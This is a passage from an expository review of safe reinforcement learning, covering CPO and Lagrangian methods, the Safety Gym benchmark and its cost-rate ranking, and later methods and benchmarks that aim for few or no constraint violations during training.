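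*Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) shows that the problem comes partly from how the bound depends on the discount. The bounds behind TRPO and CPO become infinitely loose as the discount approaches 1, although the real difference between two policies, measured per step, stays finite. The paper derives a bound on the change in return that does not have this defect.

The bound is loose, but it describes the worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller. TRPO has an equally weak guarantee that its return won't fall, and in practice its return usually rises. Still, with these settings the bound gives almost no assurance that CPO keeps to a limit, so the claim that it does depends on experiments.

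### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle, with no walls to hold it in. The best safe route follows the circle within the strip and then runs along the strip's edges. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and must avoid bombs, each of which counts 1 toward the constraint. A simple point-shaped robot and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a humanoid did only Circle. Each of the five combinations of robot and task had one constraint.

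Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method. To make the comparison fair, they gave it the same trust-region updates as CPO, so the two differed essentially only in how they set the weight on cost. They ran each algorithm with five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others, and plotted average cost against the number of updates, with the cost limit marked for reference.

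They judged safety by looking at these curves. CPO's cost moved almost directly to the limit and stayed near it, matching it almost exactly in the two point-robot tasks. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected first. With this method, the ant in the Circle task kept roughly to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at a very high value of 1,000 prevented violations in the point-robot tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

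A third comparison supported the argument against fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant in the Circle task earned a high return but accumulated very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

This was good evidence that CPO reacts faster than a Lagrangian method when an agent suddenly acquires a new skill. It was weaker evidence about the size of the violations, because Achiam and colleagues reported no total or average over training. Most of the curves showed the shaped cost. A policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets it on the real cost, so plotting the shaped cost did not hide violations, but it makes it harder to tell how much the additional network contributed to CPO's results. In a separate comparison on the real cost, CPO without shaping came close to satisfying the constraint, and shaping removed almost all of the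 remaining error.

According to the appendix, CPO worked for the ant and the humanoid only after Achiam and colleagues changed a setting in how it estimated cost advantages, a detail that looks more important in hindsight. With the original setting, CPO greatly overestimated how quickly cost would respond to a change in the weights, and so took unsafe steps.

### Safety Gym

By 2019 there were several algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning but no common set of tasks for comparing them. Ray and colleagues released the Safety Gym benchmark that year to provide one, and argued that constraints should be the standard way to state safety requirements.

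That case rested partly on the argument against fixed penalties and partly on engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from *hazards*, the conditions that lead to harm. A constraint states such a requirement directly. Its cost limit also marks the point where the system is safe enough and lowering the cost further brings no useful gain. Methods that balance several objectives have no standard way to mark this point. Ray and colleagues were arguing for constraints in general, not for one algorithm or one kind of limit. Their framework allows limits on the average cost over all episodes, but also, for example, on the average over the worst ones.

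The benchmark has three robots. Point can turn and drive forward or backward, Car has two wheels that it must coordinate, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the correct button among several, and pushing a box to a goal. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained versions, the second harder and more crowded with unsafe objects, for a total of 18. Nine more versions have no constraints and are for debugging.

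The things to avoid vary by task and include marked areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Every unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, whatever the robot did wrong. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one safe route. Ray and colleagues considered fixed layouts a weakness of many earlier benchmarks.

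In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) called Safety Gym's hazards "crude representations" of those in robotics. In his view, the benchmark can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not whether a particular system is safe enough to use in the real world.

### Cost rate and the ranking rule

Ray and colleagues recorded three numbers for each training run: the policy's average return, its average episode cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. They called the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and gave several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a total, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also counts every cost, including those below the limit. Suppose one run has a steady episode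 cost of 25 and another a steady 5. Both would score zero on a measure that counted only the cost above a limit of 25, although the first run contains five times as many unsafe steps.

With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, the average training episode meets the limit if the cost rate is at most 25/1,000 = 0.025.

Ray and colleagues also named the cost rate's main weakness, which is that it can be the same for a stable run and an unstable one. If the episode cost is always 25 in one run and alternates between 0 and 50 in another, then after 10,000 episodes each run has 250,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million, a cost rate of 0.025. The first run never exceeds the limit of 25, while the second exceeds it by 25 steps in 5,000 episodes, for a total excess of 125,000 steps. Ray and colleagues agreed that the unstable run is clearly worse, but considered the cost rate a good measure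 on balance.

A measure of excess cost would tell these two runs apart. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) use one called *cost regret*, which sums only the amounts by which policies exceed the cost limit, so a cautious policy cannot offset a dangerous one. But cost regret cannot distinguish a steady cost of 25 from a steady cost of 5, since neither exceeds the limit. Ray and colleagues counted all costs to capture such differences. Neither measure shows whether the unsafe steps are scattered or consecutive, which Eckel and colleagues set out to measure in 2024.

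The cost rate can also improve just because training lasts longer. Suppose an agent has an episode cost of 200 for its first 1,000 episodes and 10 after that. After 10,000 episodes its cost rate is 0.029, which is above the target. After 100,000 it is 0.012, although the early damage is the same. Ray and colleagues also mention this problem and advise caution when runs differ greatly in length.

They rank any agent whose final policy meets the limit above any agent whose final policy does not, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet the limit after equally long training, one *dominates* the other if it has a higher return and no higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate and no lower return. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

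Under this rule, accidents during training count for less than the paper's title suggests. The rule compares cost rates only between agents whose final policies have passed the test. An agent that causes few accidents while learning but finishes with an episode cost of 30 therefore ranks below one that causes thousands and finishes with 20.

### The re-test

Ray and colleagues tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods. TRPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for cost to TRPO, and PPO-Lagrangian does the same for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). They also ran plain TRPO and PPO, which ignore cost, to check that reward and safety conflicted in these tasks. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, with three seeds for each task.

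Returns and costs differ widely between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of plain PPO on the same task before averaging. For the violation, they compared how far the episode cost at the end of training lay above the limit:

$$\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)}$$

For example, if PPO ends with an episode cost of 125 and another agent with 75, the second agent's violation is 50/100 = 0.5. These are the averages over all 18 tasks:

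| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO's average violation was 59% as large as that of an algorithm that makes no attempt to be safe. The Lagrangian methods had average violations close to zero, and their cost rates were less than half of CPO's. Both beat CPO under the ranking rule, even though CPO earned more than twice as much reward. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, since TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate.

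"Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) found that CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues state that their result contradicts this finding, and OpenAI announced the result as "overturning a previous result in the field". The result does not contradict CPO's worst-case bound, which allows costs far higher than any CPO incurred.

The Lagrangian methods were safer, but TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 70% lower than TRPO's, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 76% lower than PPO's. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the unconstrained algorithms get part of their return by driving through hazards. The table cannot show how much, because it compares each algorithm with plain PPO and not with the best policy that meets the limit.

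The averages also hide large differences between the robots:

| Robot | Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.514 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.274 |
| Car | CPO | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.545 |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.244 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |

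On Doggo, CPO finished with a larger violation than plain PPO and about half the return. The Lagrangian methods met the limit but learned almost nothing, with returns of 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. A robot that makes no progress on its task has few chances to hit anything, so the Doggo tasks, a third of the total, are weak evidence about whether these methods can combine safety with useful behavior. The Point tasks are better evidence, since TRPO-Lagrangian kept more than half of PPO's return with almost no violation. On the more crowded of the two levels, however, neither Lagrangian method had an average return above 0.153.

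The cost rates in these tables are relative to PPO's, so they do not show whether the average training episode met the limit. A relative rate of 0.265 corresponds to the target of 0.025 only if PPO's rate is about 0.094, or 94 unsafe steps per episode. On tasks where PPO's rate was higher, an agent with the same relative rate exceeded the limit on average over training, even if its final policy met it.

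### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Achiam, who had helped develop CPO, wrote the re-test with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei, who had not worked on CPO. His involvement makes a careless or deliberately poor implementation unlikely, and he had no obvious reason to want his own algorithm to do badly.

Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder than those of 2017. In his thesis, Achiam concluded more specifically that the surrogate cost was a poor estimate of the true cost. The surrogate stayed within the limit during the experiments, so CPO was solving the problem it had been given, but the true cost exceeded the limit. The robot that drifts toward the zone shows one way this can happen. Achiam presents the explanation as a conjecture and does not measure the size of the error.

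The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximate estimates, yet they largely kept to the limit, perhaps because they set the weight on cost differently from CPO. Suppose the measured cost is 40 and the surrogate predicts that the next update will lower it to 25, but it stays at 40. CPO then starts again from the new measurement, with no record of the failed prediction, and can repeat the mistake many times. In the Lagrangian methods, the weight is a multiplier that keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, so if the error persists, the weight eventually becomes large enough to correct it.

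*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) attributes CPO's errors to more specific causes: the limited number of sampled episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the inversion of the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight in the network. The paper proposes an algorithm that avoids the last two, and reports that the algorithm outperforms CPO.

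Milosevic and colleagues blame CPO's violations on noisy estimates of the cost advantage and on how late the constraint takes effect. As in the example with two weights, CPO ignores cost until an update would cross the limit. It therefore approaches the limit without slowing down, and a small error is enough to push it past. Their own algorithm redefines the distance between policies so that it grows without bound as a policy nears the limit. The trust region then contains only safe policies, and the agent slows down before it reaches the limit. In theory this rules out violations for an agent that starts with a safe policy, but the new distance also depends on estimated costs, so in practice the algorithm still needs a recovery step.

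The re-test differed from the 2017 experiments in ways that allow other explanations. Ray and colleagues left out a network that the original design had used to predict unsafe states and compensate for approximation errors. They also used larger policy networks and, for Point and Car, rollouts of 30,000 steps instead of the original 50,000 or 100,000. Shorter rollouts make estimates noisier. They tuned each algorithm by hand and warned that their results might not show any of them at its best. Achiam observes in his thesis that reported differences between deep learning methods often come from small, undeclared differences in tuning.

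The re-test still counts against the 2017 claim, because it shows that CPO's success depended on the tasks and settings and that the guarantee did not prevent violations when these changed. The missing prediction network alone is unlikely to explain a violation more than half as large as PPO's, since CPO had come close to the limit without it in 2017. But Ray and colleagues did not run CPO with that network on the new tasks, and it might have reduced the gap.

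Achiam's next project combined the strengths of the two approaches. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, kept the Lagrangian method but changed how it sets the price, in order to reduce the swings in cost that CPO had been designed to prevent. They treated the problem as one of feedback control, like holding a room at a set temperature. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier depends on the accumulated excess over the limit. They added one term for the current excess and one for any recent rise in cost:

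$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\big)$$

Here *I* is the accumulated excess, $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is an earlier measurement of the cost, and the designer chooses the three constants *K*. If the cost is 80, the limit 25 and $K_P$ 0.002, the first term immediately adds 0.11 to the Lagrange multiplier and falls to zero as soon as the cost returns to 25. The accumulated excess shrinks only once the cost is below the limit, which is why the ordinary method overcorrects. In one of the Doggo tasks, the ordinary method's cost swung above and below the limit throughout training, and the new terms removed most of the swings. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results in Safety Gym up to that time.

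The 2019 ranking of the algorithms has not held everywhere either. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares a new method with older ones on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian often had poor returns, poor safety or both. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were safer than the new method on some of the harder tasks, but often with very low or negative returns. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on those tasks.

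## 2020 to 2023: Methods that report few or no violations during training

CPO and the Lagrangian methods start with a random policy and learn what is dangerous from the violations that occur during training. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tried to reduce these violations much further, and some reported none. Whether a method can guarantee zero violations depends on what it is given before training starts.

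### Two untried doors

Suppose a robot faces two doors that look exactly alike. It has never opened either, there is a fatal drop behind one of them, and it has to go through one. If it picks the left door with probability *p*, it fails with probability *p* when the drop is on the left and 1 − *p* when it is on the right. If both cases are equally likely, the probability of failure is

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

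The result does not depend on *p*, so a better learning algorithm cannot improve on it. No learner can be guaranteed to fail less than half the time in both cases.

The argument rules out a guarantee of zero failures, but failures can still be rare. If one door in 1,000 is fatal, the first choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the robot. The argument also assumes that the robot has no other information or help. It no longer applies if the robot knows that a third door is safe, if someone can pull it back from the threshold, or if nearby readings reveal what is behind a door, as they did for Turchetta and colleagues' rover. Such information or help has to come from outside the learning process.

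Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that zero failures is "impossible" if the only safety information an agent gets is a signal that it has just failed. The agent must fail a few times to learn. Luo and Ma (2021) make the same point in *Learning Barrier Certificates* about algorithms that learn safety by comparing safe episodes with unsafe ones. Even on a simple pendulum, such algorithms needed at least 80 unsafe episodes.

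### Learning about danger from failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore tried to make failures rare. In their tasks a failure, such as a fall, ends the episode, and the designer sets a limit χ (chi) on the probability of failure per episode. A neural network, the *safety critic*, estimates $Q_C(s,a)$, the probability of a later failure if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Such a network can be badly wrong about actions the agent has seldom tried, and underestimates are the dangerous errors. The researchers make the critic err in the other direction by training it to minimize

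$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-Q_C^{\text{target}}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term fits the estimates to the failures in the stored data *D*. The terms in the large brackets lower the estimate for actions in the data and raise it for actions that the current policy π would choose. These effects largely cancel for actions that are common in both, but the estimate ends up too high for actions that the policy favors and that are rare in the data. The number α sets the strength of this bias.

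Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if

$$Q_C(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V_C)$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With a discount γ of 0.99, a limit of 0.05 and a recent failure rate of 0.02, an action passes if its estimated probability of failure is at most 0.0003. If the recent rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative and no true probability can meet it. The agent draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. It therefore always acts, even when every option looks dangerous.

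The updates to the policy use the same kind of trust region as CPO. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy satisfies

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\chi+\zeta+E-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V_C$ is the policy's probability of failure, ζ (zeta) is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, *E* is the worst-case excess from CPO's guarantee, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The new idea is to make Δ large enough to cancel *E*. In the worst case the researchers consider, where the largest expected cost advantage is 2, Δ must exceed $2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 28 at their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Advantages here are differences between two probabilities, so the critic cannot overestimate one by more than 2. Unless the true advantages are far below the worst case, the theorem does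 not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit at these settings, and the evidence for the method has to come from its tests.

Those tests covered five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, and failed after spending 25 steps in the traps. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it in one task, and push a block without leaving a marked area in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The tests compared the conservative critic with an algorithm that ignored safety, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty for failure, a safety critic without the deliberate bias, and CPO. Over four seeds, the conservative critic had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, and its reward was similar or better.

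The method still failed quite often at the start, even with χ set to zero, because an untrained critic cannot yet predict danger. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Outside knowledge also helped. For the walking task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started all the methods from a controller that could already stand. In a separate test with the car, they gave the critic 1,000 examples labeled safe or unsafe before training, which reduced failures considerably.

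A guarantee on the total damage is possible without any known safe action, as Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, show for problems with a finite number of states. Each state has an unknown cost *c*(*s*) between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold τ. The agent sees a noisy reading of the cost only when it arrives. The measure of harm is the *step-wise violation*

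$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\;c(s_h^k)-\tau\big)$$

over *K* episodes of *H* steps. With a threshold of 0.3, each visit to a state with cost 0.8 adds 0.5, and no number of visits to safer states takes it away again. This is stricter than cutting off negative values episode by episode, where a safe step can still offset a dangerous one within the same episode.

Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats unfamiliar states as safe, the opposite of the conservative critic's bias. It keeps a list of the states that have followed each action. The lists start out empty, so it treats every action as safe at first. Working backward from the end of the episode, it labels a state *potentially unsafe* if every action there might lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. This definition resembles Hans and colleagues' definition of a supercritical state. The agent then plans for reward using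 only actions that avoid unsafe and potentially unsafe states.

Sometimes an action leads to a state that is not yet on its list, and the plan for the rest of that episode may then be wrong. With *S* states and *A* actions, this can happen at most *S*²*AH* times, and each surprise can spoil at most *H* steps. The noise in the cost readings adds a second source of violations. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total over *T* = *HK* steps is at most

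$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2$$

The average violation per step therefore shrinks toward zero, but the total does not. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the agent can distinguish safe states from unsafe ones sooner, and the square-root term is replaced by one that does not grow with *T*.

For a problem with 100 states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, the first term of the bound is 10,000 after a million steps. The second is four million, which is more than the violation from spending all million steps in the worst possible state. The bound becomes informative only after several million steps. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable in general. If an algorithm loses at most a twenty-fourth of the highest conceivable total reward on every problem, compared with the best safe policy, then on some problem its expected violation must grow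 at least in proportion to √(*ST*). In their simulations, SUCBVI approached the best reward available to a safe policy, while algorithms designed to limit average cost settled on policies that still entered unsafe states.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

*DOPE* assumes that the designer supplies a safe baseline policy and knows its expected episode cost, $C_b$, which must be strictly below the cost limit *d*. The algorithm must then learn a better policy without exceeding the limit during training.

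The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate rewards, costs and the probabilities of the next states. It makes each cost look worse than the estimate:

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta_c(s,a)+H\,\beta_p(s,a)$$

The two β terms cover possible errors in the cost and in the transition probabilities. Both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so after 400 trials they are about a tenth of what they were after four. This pessimism keeps the agent away from actions it knows little about, and on its own would stop the agent from learning. DOPE therefore adds a bonus to the reward of seldom-tried actions. It also plans with the plausible set of transition probabilities that gives the best predicted result. These two forms of optimism explain the "doubly optimistic" in its name.

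Early in training the error terms are so large that no policy appears to meet the limit. The agent then simply repeats the baseline, for a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-C_b)^2}$$

Halving the margin between the baseline's cost and the limit makes this phase four times as long. One test problem has 21 states, two actions, ten-step episodes and a margin of 4. The formula gives about 550,000 episodes for this problem, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

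With high probability, every policy in training then has an expected cost within the limit, which is what Xu and colleagues call safe exploration. Individual episodes may still exceed the limit. The test problems were small. In one, the agent moves around a ring of three states. In another, with 21 states, it keeps a video buffer from running empty while limiting its use of an expensive fast connection. DOPE had no violations over 20 runs and learned faster than an earlier algorithm with the same guarantee, which was so cautious that it kept to its baseline for long stretches. The baselines came from solving each problem with a cost limit one fifth as high, which was possible because the experimenters knew the environment completely. Less cautious baselines helped only a little, so having a baseline mattered more than which one was used.

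Luo and Ma also begin with a safe policy of little value, but they work with neural networks and continuous states, and they want to keep every state the agent visits safe. Their tool is the *barrier certificate*, a function *h* that separates the states from which a policy stays safe from all others. For a policy π that starts in state $s_0$, it must satisfy

$$h(s_0)\ge 0,\qquad h(s)<0\ \text{ for every unsafe } s,\qquad h(s)\ge 0\;\Rightarrow\; h(s')\ge 0$$

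where *s′* is any state that might follow when the agent acts by π in *s*. The agent starts where *h* is not negative, and no step can take it to where *h* is negative, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a car is approaching a wall and the policy brakes at 1 m/s², so that at speed *v* the car needs *v*²/2 meters to stop. Let *h* be the distance to the wall minus this stopping distance. Ten meters from the wall, a car at 4 m/s has *h* = 10 − 8 = 2, and *h* stays at 2 while it brakes. At 5 m/s, *h* is −2.5, so the car will hit the wall even if it starts braking ten meters away.

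Engineers usually design such functions by hand. Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS, learns one, and repeats four steps:

1. It collects data by adding noise to the current policy's actions. It tries up to 100 noisy actions and uses one that the certificate accepts, or the policy's own action if there is none.
2. It trains five neural networks to predict the next state and treats their five predictions as the range of what might happen.
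3. It trains the certificate. The formula for *h* builds in the first two conditions. For the third, the algorithm searches for states inside the certified region from which a predicted step would leave it, and changes *h* to remove them.
4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy inside the certified region.

As the predictions improve, their range narrows and the certified region can grow. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, because the five predictions may all be wrong in the same way and the search may miss a bad state.

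Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, each with two to four state variables. In three of the tasks, the best policy comes close to the safety limit. One of these rewards the agent for swinging the pole as far as possible without going past about 86°. CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs per task, while the other methods often had hundreds. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose only safeguard here was a penalty for failing, earned more reward than CRABS on both cart tasks. Luo and Ma left larger problems open because they found it hard to learn accurate enough predictions for them.

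The count of zero violations excludes the training that produced the initial safe policy. Luo and Ma ran SAC for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first one that was safe. SAC violated the safety limits many times in their main comparison, so it very probably did so here too. For the two cart tasks, they also trained the prediction networks in advance on 500 safe episodes. The comparison was fairly even, because SAC and CPO started from the same safe policy and the other two methods received 40,000 steps of earlier data whose violations were not counted either.

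### Stopping before a violation

A known safe policy is one way past the two doors, and a way to call off the attempt is another. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on the second. They first state a *generalized safe exploration problem*:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[g(s_h,a_h)\le b_h\big]=1\ \text{ for every step } h$$

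The function *g* gives the cost of a step, and the threshold $b_h$ may change from step to step, as long as the agent knows its current value. One formula can therefore cover several kinds of limit. If an episode has a cost budget of 20 and the agent has used 15, the threshold for the next step is 5 (ignoring any discount on later costs). A fixed threshold limits the cost of each step, and Wachi and colleagues show that the formula also covers limits on visits to unsafe states. It does not cover the usual CMDP limit on average cost, which lets one episode make up for another. Wachi and colleagues consider an average limit unsuitable for a planetary rover, because a single violation may destroy the rover.

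Their algorithm, MASE (Meta-Algorithm for Safe Exploration), needs an *uncertainty quantifier*. This is an error margin Γ(*s*, *a*) around the estimated cost μ(*s*, *a*) that is wide enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to contain the true cost for every state and action at once. The agent may take an action only if

$$\mu(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\le b_h$$

With a threshold of 0.5, an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.1 passes, and one of 0.3 ± 0.4 does not, although the second action may well be safe. If nothing passes, the agent triggers an *emergency stop*, which returns it to the starting state before any harm occurs. The action that led to this dead end then receives the reward

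$$\hat r=-\frac{c}{\min_a \Gamma(s',a)}$$

where *s′* is the state in which it had to stop and *c* is a positive constant. With *c* = 1, the penalty is 2 when the smallest margin is 0.5, and 100 when it is 0.01. Early stops are often false alarms caused by wide margins, so they cost little, and the algorithm recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve. Any standard learning algorithm can then maximize the modified reward.

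The safety proof assumes that the error margins are valid and that stopping works from every state the agent can reach. Under these assumptions, the agent either takes an action whose cost is within the threshold or stops. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that valid error margins are very hard to obtain in general. They prove that margins exist when the costs follow certain simple statistical models, and they use a deep Gaussian process for more complicated tasks.

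In one experiment, the agent explored 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 squares. MASE and an earlier method, SNO-MDP, earned the same reward without violations when the threshold was fixed. With a changing threshold, MASE again had no violations and earned 2.4 times as much reward as SNO-MDP, which had 87 violations. SNO-MDP cannot handle a changing threshold, so the second result confirms that the new formulation is useful but provides little evidence about how well MASE learns.

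The main experiment used two of the easier Safety Gym tasks, with a budget of 20 unsafe steps per episode. TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian repeatedly exceeded the budget, even at the end of training. Sauté RL, a 2022 method that also aims to keep each episode within its budget, exceeded it in some episodes. MASE never did, though its final policies earned less reward than those of the other methods. "No violations" here means that no episode exceeded the budget, so the robot could still enter hazards. Wachi and colleagues also placed the obstacles at fixed positions so that a safe route existed, which removed the changing layouts that Ray and colleagues had built into the benchmark.

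MASE relied heavily on the emergency stop. The Point robot used it in 154 of 500 episodes and the Car robot in 397. In the last 100 episodes, they still used it in 24 and 46, respectively. Stopping is easy in a simulator, but someone may have to carry a real robot back, and Wachi and colleagues list the expense of this as a main limitation. The timing of the stop also mattered. Wachi and colleagues tested a method that ends an episode immediately after a violation, and it learned about as fast as MASE but violated the constraint in most episodes. MASE did better because its error margins triggered the stop before a violation.

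### What each learner was given

| Method | Promise during training | Supplied before training | Tests | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative safety critic | Bound on each policy's probability of failure | A failure signal, and a standing controller for the walking task | Five simulated robot tasks | Up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods |
| SUCBVI | Total violation grows with the square root of the number of steps | A starting state from which a safe policy exists | Small simulated problems | Some, at a falling rate |
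| DOPE | Expected cost of every policy within the limit, with high probability | A safe baseline policy and its cost | Small problems, including ones with 3 and 21 states | None on average cost |
| CRABS | No formal promise; the aim is zero | A safe initial policy and a description of the unsafe states | Four pendulum and cart tasks | None |
| MASE | Every step within its threshold, with high probability | An emergency stop and valid error margins | Grids and two Safety Gym tasks | None |

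As expected, the methods with no violations all had a safe policy or an emergency stop, and the methods with neither had some violations. The absence of violations may therefore reflect what the designers supplied rather than how the learner behaved. A program that only repeated DOPE's baseline policy would also have no violations. Zero violations is an achievement only if the method also earns a return well above that of its starting policy.

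Prior knowledge is not enough by itself, though. SAC and CPO started from the same safe policy as CRABS and still violated the limits many times, as did a version of CRABS with a hand-made certificate instead of a learned one. A safe starting policy made zero violations possible on these tasks, but whether an algorithm achieved that depended on how it explored.

Defenders of these methods can reply that real systems often come with such knowledge. A chemical plant has a controller before anyone tries to improve it by learning, and a factory arm has a stop button. Few engineers would connect a network with random weights to expensive machinery, so a proof that such a network must cause accidents matters little to them. Wachi and colleagues consider an emergency stop a natural assumption where safety is critical, and several methods after 2023 explicitly start from a known safe policy.

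The reply is good if the assumption is true of the actual machine. A factory arm can stop almost anywhere in its range, but a drone over water cannot safely switch off its motors. How the designers got their knowledge also matters. An existing controller needs no further training, but Luo and Ma first had to train their safe policy by trial and error. On a real robot, any accidents during that initial training would count toward the total.

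## 2022 to 2024: Benchmarks that grade the finished policy, and the forms a constraint can take

The methods of 2020 to 2023 were presented as causing few violations during training, so their designers had to count those violations. The larger benchmarks of the period covered training much less. Three of them extended Safety Gym between 2022 and 2024. All three tabulate the return and cost of the finished policy, but only one also tabulates the cost incurred during training.

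### Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four simulated robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) with four tasks. Circle and Gather come from the 2017 CPO experiments, and Reach resembles Safety Gym's goal task. In Run, the robot earns reward for running between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses them or goes too fast.

Gronauer leaves safe exploration during training out of scope, although researchers could use the software to study it. Engineers often train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to a real robot, so only the transferred policy has to be safe, and failures in the simulator can even help the agent learn. This reasoning is sound when training happens in simulation, but it doesn't cover the case that motivated Safety Gym, in which the agent learns in the real world.

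During training, the robot adds random noise to its actions, which shrinks toward zero and is switched off for the final test. For each task, Gronauer trained every constrained algorithm with nine settings and four seeds per setting, then reported the setting with the best return among those that met the limit. Each reported score therefore required 36 training runs, and violations during those runs don't count toward it.

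TRPO-Lagrangian beat the other constrained algorithms on 10 of the 16 tasks. CPO met the cost limit on 13 tasks without its extra prediction network. It had also lacked that network when it failed in Safety Gym, and Gronauer attributes the difference to the noise, which stayed constant in the 2019 tests. These results cover only finished policies. Costs during training are shown as curves, and every algorithm violated the constraints during training. Gronauer concluded that on-policy methods of this type may be unsuitable for safe exploration with real robots.

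*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated Safety Gym and came with a library of 16 algorithms. Its 54 test tasks are 40 navigation tasks, six in which a robot earns reward for speed but must keep to a speed limit, and eight in which several agents each control part of one body. The cost limit is 25 for every task.

Ji and colleagues also compared three implementations of CPO on ten of these tasks: their own, one from the software released with Safety Gym, and Gronauer's. On the four navigation tasks, all three exceeded the limit, with costs 1.1 to 3.65 times as high. On the six speed tasks, Ji and colleagues' version always met the limit. CPO's failure in Safety Gym therefore recurred on similar tasks, even with Gronauer's code, but not on every kind of task.

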